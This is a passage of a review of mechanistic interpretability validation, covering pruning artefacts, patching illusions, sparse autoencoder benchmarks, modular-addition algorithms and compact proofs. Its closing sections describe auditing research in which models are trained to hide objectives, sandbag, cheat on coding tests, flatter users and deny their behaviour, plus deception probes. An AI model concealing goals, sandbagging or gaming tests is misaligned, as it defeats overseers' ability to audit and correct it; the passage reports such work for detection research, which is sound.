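A control can also use a trained network and an absurd task. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with nearly all weights set to zero, hoping to make their circuits easier to understand. They extracted each circuit by pruning the model to a small set of nodes that could do a task while the other nodes were fixed at their average values.

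A researcher who repeated the work got similar results at first. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits seemed to make sense. For prompts of the form "when Rita went home, she", about ten nodes were enough to choose the right pronoun. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Neither word is a sensible continuation, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95 per cent of the time.

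Thirty nodes is more than ten, so the real task was easier for the method. But the pruned model did things the original did not. In the original, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right next word is "him". The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could either match the first name's gender or pick the opposite of the second's. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the resulting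 circuits did well on the training task, but many of those gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

One cause may be the model's last normalisation step, which rescales activity to a standard size. After pruning removes most of the activity, this rescaling turns a weak push towards the right word into a strong one. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It improved their answers on same-gender prompts in the larger model but worsened them in a smaller one.

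The researcher had also set the discarded nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against this pruning procedure than against training models with sparse weights. They also show a risk in ranking methods by how small a circuit can be while still doing the task, since an optimiser can improve the score by finding a new way to do the task.

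### The subspace-patching illusion

Activation patching can create a mechanism too. Researchers often want to patch a single direction in a model's activity and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are the activity on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

patched b = b + (v·a − v·b)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction in a model's activations, which replaces the value along that direction on one prompt with its value on another, can change the answer even when the model does not use that direction to tell the prompts apart. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second can change the output, but it is zero on both prompts. Patching a direction that combines the two makes the second number nonzero,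 which can change the output.

1. The activity is a = (1, 0) on prompt A and b = (−1, 0) on prompt B. The output depends only on the second number, so it is 0 both times.
2. A researcher patches along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v·a = 1/√2 and v·b = −1/√2, a difference of √2.
3. Multiplying √2 by v gives (1, 1). Adding this to b gives (0, 1).
4. The second number is now 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1.

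Copying all of A's activity into B gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. The patch made the diagonal seem to carry the information that distinguishes the prompts by turning a difference the model ignores into a value that neither prompt produces.

Using an automatic search, Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences. It was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit, yet patching it seemed to change the model's information about the names' positions. They do not reject the method altogether, because they found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further checks. They also argue that editing a fact in a model's weights can work the same way, which would explain why such edits sometimes succeed in layers that do not appear to store the fact.

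Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Makelov's test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that later layers ignore and checks whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues point out that a correct explanation can fail this test. Their example is a network whose hidden values are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃. Because h₂ is always 0, the output comes from h₃. Patching h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but removing the ignored part of that direction reduces the patched output to 1.8.

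This calculation uses the shortened direction without rescaling it, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling it to that length gives 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse. Their broader point still holds. The diagonal between h₁ and h₂, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network.

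Wu and colleagues also object to the language-model evidence. In the layers where Makelov and colleagues reported illusions, patching produced the intended answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured a shift in the scores of the two names, which can be large without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues consider 4.2 per cent a failure to find anything and say they routinely see much higher figures in their own work.

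Both teams accept the algebra but disagree about whether an effect that appears only under intervention shows how the model works. Such an effect shows what the network could do, but a claim about what it does on ordinary text needs further evidence, such as evidence that the whole component matters and that the patched activity resembles something real inputs produce.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

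A method can beat every random control and still perform worse than a tool that takes minutes to build. Researchers have compared SAEs with two such tools, linear probes on the model's activity and difference in means. Difference in means finds a direction for a concept by subtracting one average of the model's activity from another, much as Lindsey did for bread in the introspection test.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Probes that used only a few SAE features did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had hoped SAEs would help most. Training SAEs on chat data only partly closed the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still expected SAEs to be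 somewhat useful for exploring models and data.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets. They included conditions that might favour SAEs, such as very few examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but with 113 datasets some wins will be luck. The researchers therefore tested whether choosing the method that looked best for each dataset gave better results when SAE probes were among the options, and they found no consistent improvement. Two members of the DeepMind team were co-authors, so the two studies are not fully independent.

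*AxBench* (2025), by a Stanford group that included several people who wrote the reply to Makelov, tested steering as well as detection on two Gemma models. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The combined score was low if any rating was low. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with SAE features scored below 0.2. Difference in means was much better than SAEs at detecting concepts and slightly better at steering.

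*AxBench* chose each SAE feature by its label, which mostly describes the text that activates the feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, argue that this is the wrong way to choose. Some features mainly respond to a concept in the input, others mainly push the output towards one, and few do both well. The coffee feature that made Llama avoid the word "coffin" shows how poorly a label can predict a feature's effect on the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. So part of the poor result in *AxBench* came from the choice of features and not from the SAEs. Even tripled, however, the SAEs' *AxBench* score of below 0.2 would be well short of what prompting achieved.

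In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the SAE at random values, whereas Heap's group had randomised the language model. On benchmarks, the partly random SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Either training an SAE adds little, or these benchmarks barely measure what it adds. In both cases, a good benchmark score is not a reason to believe that the SAE has found the model's own parts.

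### Artefact, useless or exploratory

These experiments support different conclusions about features and circuits, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is an artefact | The analysis does about as well where there is nothing to find | The 30-node circuit for the nonsense pronouns |
| It is real but not useful | It carries information about the model or its input, but a simpler tool does the job better | SAE features for detecting harmful requests |
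| It is useful only for exploration | It suggests ideas that hold up under other methods, but is too unreliable to act on alone | An SAE feature that draws attention to a fault in a dataset |

A feature can be real even if a linear probe outperforms it. The SAE features in DeepMind's study predicted harmful intent, though less well than the probe did. Features in a random network can also track something real, as the one for "small" tracks that word. But training did not produce that feature, so it is not evidence of what a trained model has learned.

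The argument for exploring with SAEs is that they might show an auditor a concept nobody expected, whereas a probe needs labelled examples and so can find only what someone has thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues weaken this argument somewhat, because simple methods matched SAEs at finding mislabelled data and misleading patterns in their datasets, but researchers already knew how to describe those problems. A fairer test of an exploratory tool would count how many of its unexpected suggestions turn out to be right and how many hours people spend on the wrong ones.

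## Rival explanations of the same network

A result can be reproduced, hold up across new seeds and pass random controls but still be explained wrongly, because those checks test whether a pattern exists, not what produces it. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly was an example. Rival explanations are easiest to compare in tiny networks that solve exact mathematical problems, since researchers can try every possible input and know the right answer to each.

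### Addition on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, to add modulo 113. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. From the finished network's weights and activity, they worked out how it finds the answer:

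1. It turns each number into an angle. For a modulus P, the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle.
2. It combines the two inputs by multiplication, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching rule for sines.
3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)).

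A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when c is the right answer. Take P = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 after wrapping:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
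| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the runner-up. With two, the lead grows to 1.60 because the waves peak together only at the right answer. The network that worked modulo 113 used five frequencies.

The evidence was unusually good. A sum of five such cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies clearly hurt the network's performance, while removing everything else from the scores cut its loss (its measure of error) by 70 per cent. The team also released a notebook and the trained networks.

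It was still unclear how the network's neurons carried out the multiplication, since they can only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda's team had treated this layer as a black box. It proposes that such neurons perform numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin strips.

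### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint of the two inputs. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

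This takes no multiplication of the inputs. The midpoint lies at half the angle the network needs, or directly opposite. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t doubles the angle, which also removes the ambiguity, and neurons can compute absolute values easily. The score for each candidate is then roughly

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score, so both algorithms give the right answer the highest score. The first factor shrinks as the inputs get further apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre. In the example with P = 7 and k = 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums, but the pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. Adding a second circle with k = 2 helps, because the pizza's score for 6 + 3 on that circle is 0.90.

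Both kinds of network can reach perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues needed other ways to tell them apart. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention they had set to a constant.

| Test | Clock prediction | Pizza prediction | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similarly the output responds to small changes in the first and second inputs | Differently | The same | 33% | 99% |
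| How much the right answer's score varies among pairs equally far apart, relative to all pairs | A lot | Little | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The first test works because the pizza algorithm adds its inputs first, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*. By both tests, the network with ordinary attention used the clock and the one with fixed attention used the pizza.

Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network and tried to predict its outputs from each formula. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Someone who knew only the clock formula would have found numbers arranged in a circle and a formula that explained most of the variation, and could easily have announced a successful replication.

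The explanation from Nanda and colleagues still held for the networks they studied, which had ordinary attention, but not for every network that learns the task. As Zhong and colleagues weakened the attention, networks switched from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm, and wider networks switched sooner. Some probably mixed the two. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had circular embeddings, as did 6 per cent of the four-layer networks. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later work.

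Later researchers questioned whether the clock and the pizza are really different. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) analyzes Zhong's own trained networks. In both kinds, the internal activity formed nearly the same flat disc. The clock also showed a dependence on the distance between the inputs, which was supposed to be distinctive of the pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical way to identify a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

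Zhong's measurements remain valid despite these results, because the two networks do respond differently to small changes in their inputs. Part of the disagreement is about how much two computations can differ and still count as the same algorithm, and more measurements alone won't settle that.

### Three accounts of permutations

Modular addition is one example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

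Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine rearrangements and proposed an algorithm that works for any group. It uses representation theory, where each element of a group corresponds to a matrix and multiplying the matrices combines the elements. On this account, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix that combines a and b and then undoes c. The trace is largest when the rearranged objects return to their starting positions, which means that c is correct. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's score.

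The evidence was similar to that for the clock. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in one network's scores, and removing the rest of the variation did not increase the network's loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron's input from one rearrangement took only a few distinct values, and that all the rearrangements in one coset gave the same value. A coset might contain, for example, every rearrangement that moves object 1 to place 3.

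Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. This happens if the first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place and the second moves whatever is in that place to place 5. The first rearrangement adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on where it moves object 1. The second adds the negative of the number for the place whose contents it moves to place 5. The total is zero only if both numbers are for the same place, so a zero shows that the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. Together, 25 such checks, one for each pair of object and place, identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

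The evidence from the network's outputs fits both accounts. The simplest matrix for a rearrangement has a 1 for each object's new place and 0 everywhere else, so its trace counts the objects that have not moved. The trace score for a candidate c is therefore the number of objects that c and the right answer put in the same place. Counting shared cosets gives the same number. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link and found that the ablation results also fit both theories. They could not find the tables of matrices or the matrix multiplication that Chughtai's team had reported, except in the simplest case, which tracks only whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

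They had some evidence of their own that the matrix account did not predict. For instance, when they changed the neurons to output the absolute value of their input, the loss fell. This makes sense if the network's output depends only on whether the total is zero, because an ordinary neuron can't distinguish zero from a negative number.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both accounts are incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons carry out their supposed multiplication. Stander's account did not specify the numbers the network uses, and if those numbers were badly chosen, many pairs that don't match would also come close to cancelling.

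In Wu's account, the matrices permute a small fixed set of vectors. For five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, with a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. Such a neuron fits both earlier descriptions, and Wu and colleagues prove that any neuron input fitting both must have this form. So each earlier team had correctly described half of the pattern. The new account also explains why Chughtai's networks learned one type of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. By Wu's count, the first needs 25 neurons and the second needs 100.

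Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results still appeared to support that account. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues tested their own account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this takes a lot of computing. A correct explanation should reduce the computing needed. For example, if it implies that the network treats all inputs of some kind alike, checking one of them is enough.

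A compact proof measures an explanation by how little computation the proof needs and how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the network's true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the first as a measure of the explanation's simplicity and the second as a measure of its accuracy. A tighter guarantee usually takes more computation, while proving that a network is right at least 0 per cent of the time takes none.

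Wu's proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which it prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs where the margin is larger than this possible reduction.

If the margin is 10 and the reduction can be at most 4, the real network must give the right answer. If the reduction could be 12, the proof can't count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right.

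Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy and ran about three times as fast as checking every input. For roughly half, it gave no guarantee. Many of the networks in this second group did depart from the researchers' explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. All 100 networks fitted both older descriptions, so checking those would not have revealed these gaps.

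Wu and colleagues wrote a proof based on their rivals' explanation, the coset account, and it guaranteed no more than 0 per cent accuracy for any network. They say this is not strong evidence against the account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of theirs may have been too pessimistic.

The trade-off is clearest in the work of Gross and colleagues, who trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

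| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Divide the network into its three main paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the detailed explanation as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. In a real network, small errors mostly don't build up, but a proof can rely on this only if someone can explain why. If each layer can at most double an incoming error, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1 after ten layers. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer network. When they approximated three of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

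Large models have many more layers and more possible inputs than anyone could list. A proof also needs an exact definition of correct behaviour, which is simple for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving honest advice. Until recently, people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers. On small story-writing models, the resulting bounds were informative within single layers of neurons but not for a full model.

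### Where a language model stores a fact

In language models, researchers usually have to choose between explanations without proofs. One well-known dispute concerns ROME, the method for editing a single fact whose released code contained a bug. Kevin Meng and colleagues decided where to edit by a technique they called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activity.
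2. Run it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activity at one word and layer, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Restoring the middle layers of neurons at the last word of the subject had a large effect. Meng's team took this to mean that the model stores facts there. Because ROME could change facts by editing those layers, the explanation seemed to have passed a practical test.

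Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work better in the layers where tracing shows a larger effect. They found almost no relation, and edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not picked out for the fact in question. To give the original idea a fairer test, they then tried other versions of the editing task. In one that closely resembled the tracing experiment, the tracing results helped predict success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted it far better.

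Hase's team accepted the tracing measurements but disputed the conclusion people had drawn from them. Restoring activity in part of the model shows that information about the Space Needle passes through there on its way to the answer, and editing shows that changing the weights there can alter the answer. Neither shows where the model stores the fact, which may well not be in any one layer. ROME's success was weak evidence for the storage theory because edits elsewhere could succeed too.

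### Helix or lookup table

The explanation researchers find sometimes depends on their choice of tool. Networks can learn multiplication modulo a prime number as well as addition, but their method for multiplication had seemed messy because the standard Fourier analysis showed a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this analysis suits addition and makes multiplication look more complicated than it is. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding exponents, and an analysis based on the exponents shows a few clean frequencies, much like those of the clock.

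Ordinary addition in language models may be a similar case. Attribution graphs suggest that models use a lookup table, while other methods suggest a helix. In the helix account, from Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them using trigonometry. A number's size determines how far along the helix it is, and its position around the helix repeats at regular intervals, such as every ten numbers.

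Lindsey and colleagues think the graphs did not show the helix because researchers train transcoders to preserve information but not its geometry. Ten points on a circle and ten separate features, one for each last digit, can carry the same information, but the list of features does not show that 6 is next to 7. A graph also describes a single sum, while the helix became visible only when researchers compared many. The two accounts could therefore describe the same mechanism. However, the studies did not all use the same models, and some models may rely more on memorised combinations.

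### Whether there is a single right explanation

These disputes might only mean that researchers have not yet done the experiment that would settle them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria would single out one explanation even with complete information. They trained networks on simple true-or-false functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. There was more than one in four different respects:

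- Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of one network.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match one network under interventions.
- One algorithm could match several different parts of the network's activity.

Suppose a network outputs "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check whether only the first is true or only the second is true. If both descriptions pass every intervention test, the usual criteria give no reason to prefer one over the other.

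The networks were tiny, and a large model might have fewer explanations that fit, because it has to produce the right behaviour on far more inputs. But it also has more parts in which to find a match, and nobody can list the alternatives. Researchers usually test one explanation, so they don't learn how many others would have passed.

A better experiment can rule out some rival explanations. Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect and which quantities should stay the same. Zhong's symmetry test was this kind of experiment, because the clock and pizza algorithms could not both pass it. Stander's interventions gave similar results on a network without the proposed mechanism, so they did not rule out other explanations.

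Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest it may be enough that an explanation predicts the network's behavior and lets people change it. Lindsey and colleagues expect interpretability to produce a patchwork of models at different levels, as in biology, where molecular biology and ecology both give correct accounts of the same animal.

This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations agree about whatever people use them for. The clock and pizza explanations are equally good at predicting the answers of an intact network that adds perfectly, but they make different predictions about a damaged one. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for pairs of numbers a certain distance apart. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on that distance,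 so an engineer who had mistaken one network for the other would not have known which sums to check.

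## Tests on models whose hidden behaviour is known

The arguments over clocks, pizzas and cosets were hard to settle because nobody knew in advance how the networks worked. Researchers can avoid this problem by building or altering a network so that they know part of what is inside it, then checking what a method finds, misses and reports wrongly. This breaks the experimenter's regress, because they no longer judge the method by its own results. But a method that finds what researchers planted may still miss what ordinary training produces, so the value of the test depends heavily on how realistic the model is.

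### Compiled programs and trained circuits

The simplest test models involve no training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a layer of neurons marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. An interpretability tool that gives a different account of this network is wrong.

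Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones, however. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has a direction to itself, so there is no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained small transformers to contain chosen circuits:

1. Assign each step of a known program to a component of the transformer.
2. Run the program and the transformer on two inputs, and copy the result of one step from the second run into the first. Penalise the transformer if its output then differs from the program's.
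3. Make the same kind of swap in a component that has no assigned step. Penalise the transformer if its output changes.

An older version of this training left out the last step, and the spare components did some of the computation. The full version produced 86 models. Most implement small programs like the one for counting x's, and one implements a simplified circuit for the Mary and John sentences.

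InterpBench scored five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of these models. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by following gradients. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. But planting the circuits may have affected the ranking. The models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to a perfect score, and this would put some gradient methods at a disadvantage. The planted circuits are also imperfect, because setting components outside them to zero could still change the output, though many researchers distrust that kind of ablation.

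Each of these models does a single small task, so a good score on them is only weak evidence that a method will work on a large language model. A bad score is more informative, because a method that can't find a circuit in a model this small is unlikely to find one among thousands of others.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. The benchmark includes one InterpBench model and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

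| | Circuit localisation | Causal variable localisation |
|---|---|---|
| What a method has to find | The components that produce a behaviour | Where and how the model represents a given concept |
| Tasks | Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions | The same, plus the country, continent and language of cities |
| Score on the ordinary models | How well circuits of nine sizes reproduce the model's preference for the right answer | Whether changing the concept changes the answer as predicted |
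| Best methods | Those that estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and those that learn which connections to remove | Those that learn from labelled examples |

In the second track, SAE features did no better than the ordinary units of the model's activity.

Nobody knows the right circuits in the four ordinary models, so most of this benchmark tests faithfulness rather than recovery of a planted circuit. The scores in Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, suggest that the more faithful method isn't always better at finding a planted circuit. On the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, one gradient method came within 0.03 of a perfect match with the model, a cruder variant was 0.29 away, and random circuits were 0.75 away. On the InterpBench model, which has a planted circuit and where higher scores are better, the cruder variant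 scored slightly better than the first method, at 0.78 compared with 0.71, and random choice scored 0.44.

One small model is not enough to establish a pattern, and the cruder variant was at a disadvantage on GPT-2 because it estimated the effect of replacing activity with averages, while the benchmark replaced it with activity from altered sentences. Still, a benchmark that mostly rewards matching the model's behaviour may not identify the method that best finds the right parts.

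In the shared task, other teams tried to beat the original methods and succeeded. It helped to average the scores of several methods and to discard connections whose estimated effect changed sign between data samples. In the second track, teams improved results by using more flexible, non-linear ways of reading concepts from the model's activity.

### The 2025 auditing game

Safety researchers most want to know whether a large model conceals an objective. They practise on auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

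In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws. If one gave extra marks to any answer containing a proverb, a model with this objective would add proverbs whether or not they helped the user. Marks's team used both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and also trained the model not to admit what it was doing. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving say the evidence that this objective took hold is among the best for any planted model, because the model also exploited flaws that the team had held back as a test.

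*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, so people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But the result is weak evidence of how much any one tool contributed, because each team used a mixture of methods. The same people can't repeat the game with one tool removed, since they now know the answer. In another game that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues planted sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests, in some models. Auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs could not tell which models were sandbagging.

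### AuditBench

To compare tools properly, researchers need many models with planted behaviours and auditors who don't remember earlier tests. AuditBench has 56 models and uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. All the models in the main tests are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method only shows the models good denials, and the stronger one also penalises confessions.

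The agent investigates a model until the agent has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. Using only ordinary chat, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It was a helper model that wrote many varied fragments of text for the investigated model to continue outside the chat format. None of the three best tools needed access to the investigated model's internals.

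The five interpretability tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activity in words. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change from adding an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
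| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

A tool can make an auditing agent less successful by wasting its time. Steering the models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the tool worked but the agent did not understand the result. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

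SAEs helped the agent investigate a model that criticised AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent found this behaviour in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, which showed activity related to AI governance. But it found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the text-only tools.

These rates come from one fairly small model using the tools, and a more capable auditor might have followed up the programming clue. The scoring is also generous, because an agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses and every model it examines has something to find. Including unaltered models as a null control would show how often the same agent reports a hidden behaviour that nobody planted.

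### Probes for deception

Probes for deception have a narrower purpose, which is to detect when a model says something it believes to be false. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained the most influential ones in 2025. They trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on a model hiding insider trading and on one sandbagging a safety evaluation. Ordinary logistic regression did better than probes built on SAE features. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the tests.

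The probe's headline result was catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold for flagging an answer from the scores of single tokens, but the method as described used each answer's average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers.

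A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. If researchers get a model to lie by writing "deceive the user" in the prompt, the probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie. The Apollo team guarded against one misleading cue. It told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and had it begin the same factual statement in both roles. It left out the last five tokens of each statement so the probe could not learn to detect whether the statement was true.

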